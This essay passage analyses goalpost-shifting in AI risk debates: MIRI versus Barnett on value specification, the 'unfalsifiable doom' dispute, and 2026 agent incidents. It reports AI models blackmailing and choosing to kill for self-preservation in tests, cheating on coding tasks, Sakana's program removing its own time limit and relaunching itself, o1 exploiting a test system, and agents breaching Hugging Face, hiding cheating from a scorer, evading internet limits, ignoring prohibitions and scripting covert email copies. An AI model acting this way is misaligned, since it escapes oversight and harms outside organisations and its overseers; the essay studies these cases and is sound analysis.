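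This sets a higher standard than the essay about wishes, which was about capturing the judgements "you would make". Another commenter suggested that people were using "human values" to mean either what people say they value when asked, which GPT-4 can report, or what they would value after much more knowledge and reflection, which nobody can yet look up. Barnett replied that MIRI had recommended first building an AI for limited tasks, and that Yudkowsky had called it "still difficult" to convey even a task such as curing cancer without harmful side effects. GPT-4 looked like progress on that narrower problem.

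### Asking a stranger what is good

One commenter summarized the dispute as a short exchange, which Barnett called reasonably accurate. In this summary, Yudkowsky's side says that human values are a small target that nobody will hit by chance. Barnett's side replies that there is now a very short way to point at them, by writing code for "now call GPT and ask it what's good".

Bensinger replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves any part of alignment. To count GPT-4 as a major reason for optimism, he wanted a specific way to use it. Other commenters attacked the analogy:

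- A person on the phone is less intelligent than the superintelligence asking for advice. The commenter who said this added that Yudkowsky himself gives some chance of a good outcome if people raised human intelligence directly.
- A person on the phone lacks the context of a decision and is too slow to consult about every step. A language model inside the AI could share its knowledge and check everything it did.

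Both replies show that a model could be a better adviser than a stranger, but not why the AI would keep following the advice, which Bensinger considers the main problem.

Barnett did describe a specific use, in which developers have a language model score an AI's attempts at tasks and train the AI on the scores. He thought there was a better than even chance that some such strategy would work for an AI of human-level ability, provided that people also solved *inner alignment*, which means getting the AI to adopt the goal it is trained on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, replied that solving inner alignment sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem". He added that an AI whose goal was high scores might come across a piece of harmful text that fooled the scorer, and produce it even after training had ended.

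A commenter called gallabytes suggested another use, making AI systems think aloud in text people can read. This seems the strongest practical answer to Bensinger, and Yudkowsky partly agreed with it. He said language models might be a small reason for optimism if sentences in human language ended up at the centre of an AI's thinking.

### Checking the older texts

The passages below come from Barnett's post and the discussion under it. Almost every text supports both readings.

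| Text | Support for Barnett's reading | Support for MIRI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky on wishes, 2007 | A safe wish would have to include all the judgements you would make | The passages don't deny that a machine could learn those judgements |
| Yudkowsky on categories such as "good", 2008 | He calls communication "the real problem of Friendly AI" | No training data can fully convey "good", because people haven't imagined most borderline cases |
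| Soares's paper on value learning, 2016 | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task" | A machine that understood its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended" |
| Soares's talk, 2017 | The broom's objective leaves out things Mickey cares about | Connecting the machine properly to its objective is also critical work |
| MIRI's technical agenda, 2017 | Writing out people's full intentions is "implausible if not impossible" | Developers must also build the system to pursue the goals it has understood |

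Barnett is right that MIRI described two hard problems. Yudkowsky's reply that MIRI is "always in every instance" talking about preferences is too strong, because Soares's remark about extracting preferences from a model of a human concerns getting values out of something that already represents them. MIRI's defenders also cite the title of a Bensinger essay, *The genie knows but doesn't care*. Barnett points out that the genie in that essay cares about the objective its programmers wrote but not about what they meant, which is the same failure as in the story of the broom.

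But MIRI had already said in its older texts that making a machine care is hard, and it never dropped that claim. In its agenda, MIRI also anticipated roughly what happened with GPT-4. It explained that nobody can write a rule for recognising cats in pictures, but a system can learn to do it from examples, and that the same might be true of human intentions.

The emphasis did change. Bensinger wrote that "in retrospect" MIRI should have been "more explicit about the importance of inner alignment". A reader who knew only the stories about the wish and the broom could reasonably have thought the main danger was a badly written objective. One reviewer of Barnett's post added that someone who has just read a set of essays may know their contents better than an author recalling them more than ten years later. The author's memory is evidence of what he meant, but it can't replace the texts.

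### How far should MIRI have moved?

GPT-4 learned to make moral judgements from human writing and from people's ratings of its answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a system trained this way will give answers that *appear* to show common sense. That would be a narrow solution if the answers stopped being sensible once a powerful AI began searching for outcomes that scored well. Barnett accepts that a human-level description of values could go wrong under such a search. Conversations with GPT-4 don't test this, so they can't show whether the solution is narrow.

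Mowshowitz also said that GPT-4's common sense has to be "more than zero" evidence that alignment is easier, because people would have treated a lack of common sense as bad news. If one result would count against a view, the opposite result must count in its favor, and this rule applies to MIRI whatever the older essays were about.

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans in general science, and he called this an update to "some of our models of AI". Barnett suspects that the emphasis on badly written objectives came from expecting machines to understand language only just before they became dangerous, which would leave people no time to use that ability to make them safe. He cites a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding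 an English sentence, and Yudkowsky answered "Well said". The exchange is weak evidence because the remark was about how quickly one ability would follow the other.

Yudkowsky did update, but mostly toward pessimism. He called deep learning's success a huge reason for pessimism, because nobody can see how such systems work, and language models a small reason for optimism. This could be a way to cancel out unwelcome evidence, but Bensinger says MIRI had long worked on making AI understandable, so the worry about opaque systems wasn't new.

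A rough calculation shows how much the chance of success depends on the share of the problem that specifying values made up. Suppose someone in 2016 gave humanity a 5 per cent chance of aligning a superintelligence, and saw two separate hurdles, specifying values and making the machine care about them. If specifying values was a fifth of the difficulty, the chance of clearing that hurdle was about 55 per cent and the chance of clearing the other was about 9 per cent, so removing the first raises the chance of success from 5 to 9 per cent. If the hurdles were equally difficult, the chance of clearing each was about 22 per cent, and removing one raises the chance of success from 5 to 22 per cent.

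Barnett and Soares never gave these numbers, and GPT-4 didn't remove the hurdle completely. But the example shows why Soares could accept Barnett's point and remain very pessimistic. He should still have become modestly less pessimistic, and the change should have been larger if he had earlier thought that specifying values was a bigger part of the problem.

### What would change their minds

Barnett asked Soares to name something humans could do in judging values that language models wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares at first doubted that the question would still apply once they had cleared up the misunderstanding. When Barnett pressed him, he proposed a test in which a model is trained only on data up to 1990, or on data that excludes everything his own community has written, and is then asked what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the model to come up with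 anything like the indirect proposals that Yudkowsky and others have made, such as telling the machine to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer.

The test has some good features. Soares stated it in advance and explained why he chose it. The proposals came from people who had noticed how hard it is to describe goodness directly, so a model that reinvented them would have identified the same difficulty. The cut-off also keeps the proposals out of the model's training data, so the model can't just repeat them.

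But Soares called it only "tangentially" a test of the ability in question, and said a pass wouldn't show that the AI could solve the problem. As with Pinker's remark about GPT's blunders, saying so beforehand protects him from the charge of moving the goalposts, but it also means that a failure would only weakly support his pessimism. Most people couldn't pass the test either, so it measures original philosophy more than ordinary moral judgement.

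Other commenters offered tests that are easier to run. Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but said the problem was always to make *powerful* AI care robustly. He would change his mind somewhat if developers could make a language model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, without separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky traced human values to the genome, and that GPT-4 is about a thousand times larger than the genome. On that view, it is no surprise that GPT-4 can represent human values, but it would be surprising if a model much smaller than the genome could. Trying this with a small model would test whether values are as complicated as Yudkowsky thought, but GPT-4 is too large for that test.

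### The charge that nothing could refute them

Two years later, Barnett made a broader accusation with his co-founders at the AI company Mechanize. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September. Barnett and his co-founders have an obvious stake in the matter, since they say their critics tell them their work will destroy the world, but this doesn't show that they are wrong.

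The book's central claim is that training doesn't give an AI the preferences its developers want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction but produced a species that likes ice cream. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They argue that once such an AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

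Barnett and colleagues say that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligence, and none about the systems that come before it, is "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, yet have called each new result compatible with their theory. The charge is that the two are either reinterpreting old claims or relying on claims that were always vague enough to fit anything. The 2023 dispute supports only part of this accusation. MIRI's claim that it is hard to make a machine care was old and fairly clear, but Bensinger admitted that MIRI had been wrong about when language ability would arrive.

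Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly objects that the book supports an extraordinary claim with a "daisy chain of thought experiments" instead of the extraordinary evidence it needs. Barnett and colleagues also complain that one of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI. This objection is weaker because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the book presents the story only as an example of how disaster might happen.

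### The evidence each side cites

According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of bad behaviour by AI in their book's online appendix. The two say the list fits their theory of "alien drives" much better than the view that making AI nice is easy. A commenter who signs as S.K. defended Yudkowsky and Soares in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply with further examples.

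| Evidence | Who cites it | What they take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests | Yudkowsky and Soares | AI has drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness |
| Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic made up | Yudkowsky and Soares | The same |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks | Yudkowsky and Soares | The same |
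| Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | Yudkowsky and Soares, S.K. | The same, and S.K. adds that a badly worded instruction was enough to cause it |
| ChatGPT flattered users excessively after an update, and chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide | Yudkowsky and Soares, S.K. | Training can reward something other than what the developer wants |
| GPT-4o took on a persona obsessed with spirals, and Claude models talking to each other drifted into "spiritual bliss" | S.K. | Some drives are alien and nobody can easily explain them |
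| Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting | Barnett and colleagues | The predicted alien motives aren't there |
| Models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 | Barnett and colleagues | Developers can make AI safer by finding and fixing problems |

Barnett and colleagues reply that all six of the appendix's cases are distinctly human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare. But a system that learned from human writing will nearly always resemble some human when it misbehaves, so the resemblance tells us little about what produced the behaviour. They also dismiss the strange behaviour that people can provoke with hostile prompts, because they see no reason to expect future systems to face such prompts all the time. They don't say what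 behaviour would be alien enough to count against the "human drives" theory, and unless they do, their own position has the fault they complain about. The spiral persona is a plausible example of such behaviour. S.K. also notes that human drives wouldn't be very reassuring, given what some people have done.

The cases aren't equally good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares either. S.K. attributes the flattery to training that rewarded it. If so, the model became what its developers rewarded, which fits Barnett and colleagues' claim that "you do get what you train for". But the developers didn't want flattery, and S.K. says it violated OpenAI's published rules for its models. This is very close to the story of the broom, in which the machine pursues the objective it was given and that objective leaves something out. A year after his post, Barnett called this failure a poor match for language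 models, but a milder form of it has happened.

S.K. also cites two tests of the Chinese model Kimi K2. Of the models tested, it was the least likely to encourage users' delusions in one and the least flattering to users in the other. The second result is less reliable because Kimi K2 graded itself. According to S.K., its developers trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on its own criticism, not on pleasing users. If the results hold, they suggest that developers can reduce this problem by changing what they reward, which supports Barnett and colleagues more than S.K.

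### Is friendly behaviour evidence?

Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". They argue that companies repeatedly trained the models to sound friendly, so a friendly tone shows very little about what goes on inside them. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same doubt could be raised about anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

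Comparing a friendly AI to a coworker who brings cookies leaves out the reason for suspicion. We know a great deal about coworkers in general, and nobody selected this one from thousands of candidates for looking harmless. Friendly words from an AI are therefore weaker evidence than cookies from a colleague, but they aren't worthless. If it were very hard to get these systems to behave well, we would expect more failures across millions of ordinary conversations, including in situations their training didn't cover.

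S.K. offers a different explanation for the absence of plots: no current model could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. This may be true, but if the theory predicts that weak systems will behave well until they can win, it didn't predict blackmail by a weak system. Yudkowsky and Soares can treat current behaviour as weak evidence in both directions, but they can't count the six failures in their favour and ignore the good behaviour. One commenter who sympathized with Barnett and colleagues was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would believe the same thing if none of the six cases had happened. If the commenter is right, the six cases aren't the reason they believe it, and their conclusion depends almost entirely on the theoretical argument.

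That argument is also disputed. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think training is more like a person's upbringing. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. replies that societies have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly, with less success. Another defender of the book says that how finely training adjusts the network doesn't matter, because many different sets of values would fit the same training data.

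### Predicting the end without the middle

Yudkowsky has answered earlier charges of unfalsifiability by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. This is often true. Anyone could predict that Kasparov would beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. Barnett called the answer a cop-out, arguing that people who understand a subject well enough to be confident about the outcome should be able to make some new prediction about what comes before it.

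Kokotajlo objected to the word "unfalsifiable", arguing that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If "AI will be friendly now and deadly later" can't be refuted today, then neither can "AI will be friendly now and friendly later", since both predict the same thing so far. Another commenter replied that this isn't what the word usually means. A theory that the sky is green and a theory that it isn't are both falsifiable, but a theory that it could be either is not. By that standard, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is falsifiable because a superintelligence that left people alive would refute it, though we would have to build one to find out.

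A third commenter made the most useful point, that a claim nobody can check in practice may still be true, but that holding it with high confidence is suspicious. Yudkowsky is very confident. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in April 2022 he wrote that it was "obvious at this point" that humanity wouldn't solve alignment. The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but it announced a strategy of "death with dignity". If a prediction of disaster can be tested only by letting the disaster happen, someone who is nearly certain of it needs stronger arguments than someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance.

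Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no early test would settle the matter, because developers can try out their ideas only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long stage in between, when AI systems will be like Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They say people can notice and correct problems during that stage. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares's book answer that the main lesson from weak systems so far is that they still misbehave in ways nobody expected.

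This part of the dispute can be tested before superintelligence exists. If Barnett and colleagues are right, a problem that developers fix in one model should mostly stay fixed in its successors, and serious surprises should become rarer as systems gain power. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, more powerful systems should keep failing in new ways. Neither side put the predictions quite this way, but Barnett and colleagues did say in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks were those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and gaming the reward. Readers can compare that list with the incidents of 2026.

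## Danger signs discounted after they appeared

Several AI incidents in 2026 resembled behaviour that people had earlier described as a sign of danger. Someone who plays down such an incident can be accused of shifting the goalposts. Scott Alexander's 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay, which also gave three explanations of the AI effect, described how people come to discount such signs.

Alexander recalls that in 2010 people imagined a dangerous AI would lie to users, hack its way out of a test, do things its creators never programmed and didn't want, and edit its own code to gain power. By 2024 AI had done all of these, and each seemed ordinary once people knew the cause. Language models tell users falsehoods, and Alexander says they do so "knowingly" in some internal sense, but people call the lies hallucinations and blame the training. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed its love to a New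 York Times reporter and tried to break up his marriage, it looked like buggy code. Alexander concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He can't say this reaction is wrong, since nobody wants to live in fear because GPT-4 makes up journal references, but it makes a red line hard to draw.

### Sakana and o1

His first case is Sakana's "AI scientist", a program that runs computing experiments and writes them up. Sakana gave each experiment a time limit. *The AI Scientist* (2024), Sakana's paper, reports that when some experiments ran over, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run it kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in.

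Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander could find who had examined the case in depth, wasn't impressed. The program's coding tool shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. In this case the error was that the program had exceeded its time limit, so the model removed the limit. Editing code was the program's job, and according to the paper it ran with "minimal direct sandboxing", so little separated it from the rest of the computer. People who read the released instructions found nothing that told it to leave the limit alone.

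*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story without the explanation, as a case of "sneaky ways" to run code for longer, and describes the sandbox as controlled. The 2024 paper is probably the better source on the setup, because it was written closer to the event and its admission reflects poorly on Sakana.

The second case is OpenAI's o1, the predecessor of o3. In a test before its release, OpenAI asked it to break into a protected file, but the testers had mistakenly left the file out of reach. o1 got what it needed through a misconfigured part of the testers' own system. Alexander sums this up as the testers telling a hacking AI to hack and forgetting to tell it not to hack them.

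OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and typical of the troubleshooting it expects from its models. It also said the behaviour showed signs of power seeking and *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same useful means, such as more resources. According to ZME Science, OpenAI added that the security of its test system didn't depend on the misconfigured part.

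### When a mundane cause is a good reason

The cause of an AI's behaviour usually sounds dull once an engineer has found it. If an AI did terrible damage, investigators would find a badly chosen reward, a wrong setting or a careless instruction. A mundane explanation is therefore about as likely to exist for a dangerous AI as for a harmless one, so finding one shouldn't reassure anyone by itself.

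A good reason to discount a danger sign is a specific, checkable claim that the behaviour resulted from particular instructions or a particular fault and wouldn't recur without them.

| Check | If the instructions or the fault explain the behaviour | If the system tends to behave this way |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the setup and repeat the task | The behaviour stops | It returns by another route |
| Forbid the behaviour in plain words | It stops | It sometimes continues |
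| Set tasks that don't involve hacking | It is very rare | It appears there too |
| Try a more capable model in the repaired setup | Little changes | It becomes more common |

Koppel's account of Sakana is a good reason of this kind because it offers a mechanism that could be easily tested by putting the time limit where the program can't edit it, or by telling the program to leave it alone. The explanation of o1 is fairly good too. But Alexander mentions no repeat of either test, so in 2024 both explanations were plausible guesses that nobody had confirmed.

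A good explanation may also answer one warning but not another. "It was only pursuing the goal we gave it" is a fair answer to someone who feared that AI would turn malicious, but it doesn't address the warning behind the story of the broom. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom makes this point in *Going rogue* with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that causes a catastrophe by relentlessly pursuing its only goal, making paperclips. He argues that if "it didn't go rogue" is true of that machine as well, the phrase no longer implies that there is nothing to worry about.

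### How the companies and investigators responded

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's explanation was much like the one it had given for o1. In its first statement, in July, it said the models were "hyper-focused" on solving the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. In its August technical report, it called their actions unintended and "a byproduct" of trying to solve the evaluations, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This time, though, the company called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and the world, rather than calling the behaviour benign, as AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports. Alexander's essay leaves little room for a company to name a mundane cause and still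 treat the event as serious, as OpenAI did.

OpenAI also paused some of its work. The first pause, which Axios reported in August, stopped one kind of training for two weeks. In late September, Parekh (2026) described in *AI* a second pause that covered the company's most capable models. Pauses are better evidence of concern than statements because they cost money, although a company under public pressure has other reasons to be seen pausing.

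OpenAI's safety framework also says that if a model reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, suggested that the July breach met the definition. That may be premature, because the definition requires success against *many* well-defended critical systems. But Newton asked OpenAI whether the model qualified and got no answer, and a company should be able to say whether a model has passed a milestone it wrote itself.

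METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, conducted the main independent inquiry. They estimated that about 700 agents took part and found that agents had disguised their cheating, though AND Magazine notes that the deception was aimed at an automated scorer and not at people. That detail supports the mundane explanation. But METR's report didn't assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, as Higgins (2026) points out in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. Anyone who blames the setup needs to know whether a better one would have prevented the breach, and the inquiry can't establish that.

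Other inquiries suggest that the July events weren't isolated. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation in August found agents from both companies taking unauthorized actions online. By late September, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That total probably mixes trivial incidents with serious ones, so it is a better measure of how often agents stray than of how dangerous they are.

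Helen Toner, writing in Fortune (2026), drew attention to how outsiders learn of such things. The public knew about the July breach only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it, and no existing policy on the risks of leading models would have required them to tell even the government. If companies can keep quiet, outsiders can't be sure that a behaviour has stopped. Two members of Congress responded to the breach with a different proposal, a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

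### "It's not gone rogue"

Many security experts blamed the breach on human carelessness. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the AI had "not gone rogue": "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Other specialists, in Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), called the breach a human error and a huge failure of control, because a properly isolated test should have had no way to reach the internet. A ZDNET analysis reposted by SoylentNews argued that OpenAI could have prevented the breach with a precaution that the test's own designers seem to take. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, a Georgetown researcher said that "the front door was left open" to some of the accounts the agents reached.

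Critics who hold OpenAI responsible are mostly right. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the word "rogue" lets OpenAI blame the model for a botched experiment. That complaint is fair, but a faulty setup explains only how the agents could get out, not why they then broke into a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

OpenAI had told the models to behave like attackers and had reduced their safeguards, so the July breach on its own is about as easy to discount as o1's. The facts are also in dispute. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a conservative outlet's summary of an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that engineers saw the model exploiting a weakness and let it continue. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that it first noticed suspicious activity on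 19 July, days after the breach. If the engineers did let the model continue, the case for human error is much stronger.

The explanation looks weaker once later events are put through the checks.

- **Repairing the setup.** OpenAI tightened its controls over the summer. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past its restrictions on internet access anyway, and that was what led to the second pause.
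- **Forbidding the behaviour.** Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit. This comes from a minor trade site and needs confirming, but if it's accurate, a plain prohibition wasn't enough.
- **Tasks that don't involve hacking.** On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorized recipient. It never ran them.
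- **A more capable model.** An unreleased prototype, more capable than the other model in the test, did most of the work in July. This is weak evidence, since nobody has published a controlled comparison of the two.

OpenAI's explanation of the email scripts is a good example of how to offer a mundane cause. OpenAI said the behaviour "might be rooted" in training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text the model reads, but added that it was uncertain. The explanation will justify discounting the incident if OpenAI changes that training and the behaviour disappears.

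Saying that an incident wouldn't have happened in a proper sandbox is also little comfort if the leading laboratories keep failing to build one. OpenAI's o1 got around a misconfigured test in 2024, and two years later the company failed to isolate a much more dangerous one. Anthropic then found three incidents of its own, as Haggstrom notes.

Newton collected three dismissals from replies to his posts: the attack was marketing, the agents have no intentions, and they were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. The last two could be said of anything an AI does, so they can't separate a harmless incident from a dangerous one. The marketing theory is specific to this case but weak, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing where it came from, and law enforcement got involved. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, makes a better version of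 the argument, calling the episode "primarily a public-relations story" because talk of danger also signals to investors that the technology is powerful. OpenAI may well have benefited from that framing, but the breach still happened.

Alexander writes that "everyone said" an AI editing its own code to remove restrictions would be a sign that the end had come, but most of those who said so were already worried about AI. There is no evidence that Woodward or Thickstun ever agreed, so although they may be giving a bad reason for calm, they don't appear to have moved the goalposts.

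### Was nobody frightened?

Alexander couldn't rule out a "weird vision" of a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to break out of their computers, nobody finds this scary, and it is "just another problem for the cybersecurity people". He also made the stronger claim, without qualification, that nothing will seem scary after a real AI does it.

The stronger claim has failed. The essayist Newport, himself a skeptic, collected some of the first headlines, including the Wall Street Journal's "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares". Knowing the cause didn't always make the event seem dull. A Guardian writer, reposted in SoylentNews' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents are a Wake-up Call*, accepted that the models weren't malicious and had only pursued a narrow task, but still found the episode "almost chilling in its banality". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September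 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

The public is worried too, but not all of that worry comes from the incidents. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. The researchers collected the data in the spring, before the July breach. After the breach, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported a further rise. In October, Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Another October poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose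 more data centers*, included the most relevant question. It found that 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 33 per cent a high risk of human extinction, though some of the 73 per cent may have been thinking of criminals who use AI.

By late October Higgins was complaining of panic, the opposite of what Alexander had imagined. He was right about some of it, such as claims that the agents had founded "civilizations". In November, after outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, the Homeland Security secretary said that a contact of his thought superintelligence might be responsible, though he also said he was 98 per cent sure the outages weren't cyberattacks. The causes turned out to be a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. In 2024, by contrast, people had found ordinary causes for alarming behaviour.

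The weaker claim is still open, because it describes what happens once such behaviour is routine, and a few months is too short to tell. Some signs support Alexander's view. The security experts did treat the breach as a problem for security experts. Hindustan Times says that hardly anyone cared about Hugging Face's report of an attack by an autonomous agent until OpenAI came forward five days later. The Chapman survey also found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, though that may only be because optimists use it more.

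People reacted differently to o1 and to the July breach, although the explanations were nearly the same. The reason may be that the breach harmed a company outside the laboratory. People may continue to dismiss signs that harm nobody, even though those are the ones that come early enough to be useful. OpenAI's November disclosure is one such sign, since no email was ever sent. At least one newspaper, Hindustan Times, took it seriously, reporting it alongside a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that "significant loss of control events" were already happening.

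## How the two sides revise differently

Skeptics mostly have to explain things that have happened, such as a machine winning at chess or passing for human in conversation, while people who warn of catastrophe mostly have to explain why it hasn't happened. As a result, skeptics seem to revise constantly and the other group hardly at all. The difference could come from the people themselves, from the kinds of claims they make, or from which mistakes other people notice.

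### What one event can refute

"No machine will do X without general intelligence" applies to every future machine, so one narrow machine that does X refutes it. Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's guess about chess this way. "A sufficiently capable system will be dangerous" applies only to systems above some level of ability. One disaster could confirm it, but a system that behaves well can't refute it until someone says what level is sufficient, because the system may be below that level.

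When faced with awkward evidence, skeptics typically say "it was a trick", and those who warn of catastrophe say "it's not yet capable enough". A skeptic who says that a machine did X by a trick admits that X doesn't need general intelligence, which abandons the original claim and keeps only the belief that this machine isn't general. Someone who says that a well-behaved system isn't capable enough yet gives up nothing. After ten such episodes, the skeptic has ten abandoned claims on record and looks shiftier than the person who has kept the same claim throughout, even though people are supposed to give up refuted claims.

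Good behaviour by weaker systems is still some evidence that AI will not become dangerous. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that AI will become dangerous at one of ten levels of capability, and thinks each level equally likely. That person should still be 86 per cent sure after systems pass safely through three levels, 78 per cent after six and 47 per cent after nine. The probability that the *next* level is the dangerous one rises from 9 per cent at the start to 12, 20 and 47 per cent at those same points. So a person can, without contradiction, become less sure that AI will ever be dangerous and more worried about the next model. The calculation assumes that people would notice the danger when a system reached the dangerous level. If a system could hide it, belief should fall more slowly. And if the person can add ten more levels whenever systems approach the top one, belief never has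 to fall very far.

Both sides also make claims of the other kind, as the table shows.

| Claim | Who tends to make it | Usual rescue | What would make the rescue testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine will do X without general intelligence | Skeptics | "It was a trick" | Name the trick, and a variant of X on which it fails |
| Current methods won't lead to AGI | Skeptics | "That isn't AGI", or "they added something new" | Say beforehand what would count as AGI and as a new method |
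| A sufficiently capable system will be dangerous | Those who warn of catastrophe | "Not yet capable enough" | Name the level, and what systems just below it should do |
| AGI will arrive by a given year | Those who say AGI is near, including many who warn of catastrophe | "Only the timing was wrong" | Give a new date, and say what should happen on the way |

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to make "not yet" testable. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says that more precise definitions and predictions of some earlier steps would have been better. It then supplies a definition, describes what would have to happen before 2027 for the prediction to be likely, and puts the probability that it comes true at about 6 per cent. People who warn of catastrophe could make their warnings testable in the same way. For example,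 someone who thinks that AI will turn on people once it can win could predict how a system that is almost able to win would behave.

### Reading about AI changes what seems human

The evidence that people in general redraw the line when machines advance comes from *The AI Effect* (2023), in which the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin report five studies with 5,111 participants in total. They first asked people how capable humans and AI are on 20 human attributes, and the answers sorted the attributes into two kinds. People thought AI shared some, such as using logic or language, and saw others as distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

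For the main test, Santoro and Monin divided about 800 people into two groups. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. The AI group rated distinctively human attributes, such as personality and morality, as more essential than the tree group did. Santoro and Monin ran further experiments to rule out other explanations.

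They call this result the AI effect, though Tesler's version is about what counts as intelligence and theirs is about what is essential to being human. Because participants were randomly assigned an article, the reading probably caused the difference. But the experiment compared two groups of people, so it doesn't show anyone dropping a standard they had committed to. The participants may not have been defensive. If "essential to being human" partly means "what sets humans apart", then learning that machines use language is a good reason to look for the distinction elsewhere, just as learning that crows use tools is a reason to stop defining people as the animal that uses tools.

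People's views of humans can also move the other way. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who met AI agents with social and emotional skills attributed a humanlike mind to them. They then judged other people, such as human employees, as less human than before and treated them worse. When the agents had abilities that no human could have, the effect weakened and people contrasted humans with machines instead. So how sharply people distinguish humans from machines seems to depend on which machine they have in mind.

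None of this tests people who warn of catastrophe. In an equivalent experiment, some readers would learn that an AI system had behaved well under pressure, and then all readers would be asked which traits would make an AI dangerous. If the readers who had learned about the system gave more weight to traits it hadn't yet had a chance to show, they would be shifting their criteria for danger much as Santoro and Monin's readers shifted theirs for being human.

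### Almost right, or wrong only on timing

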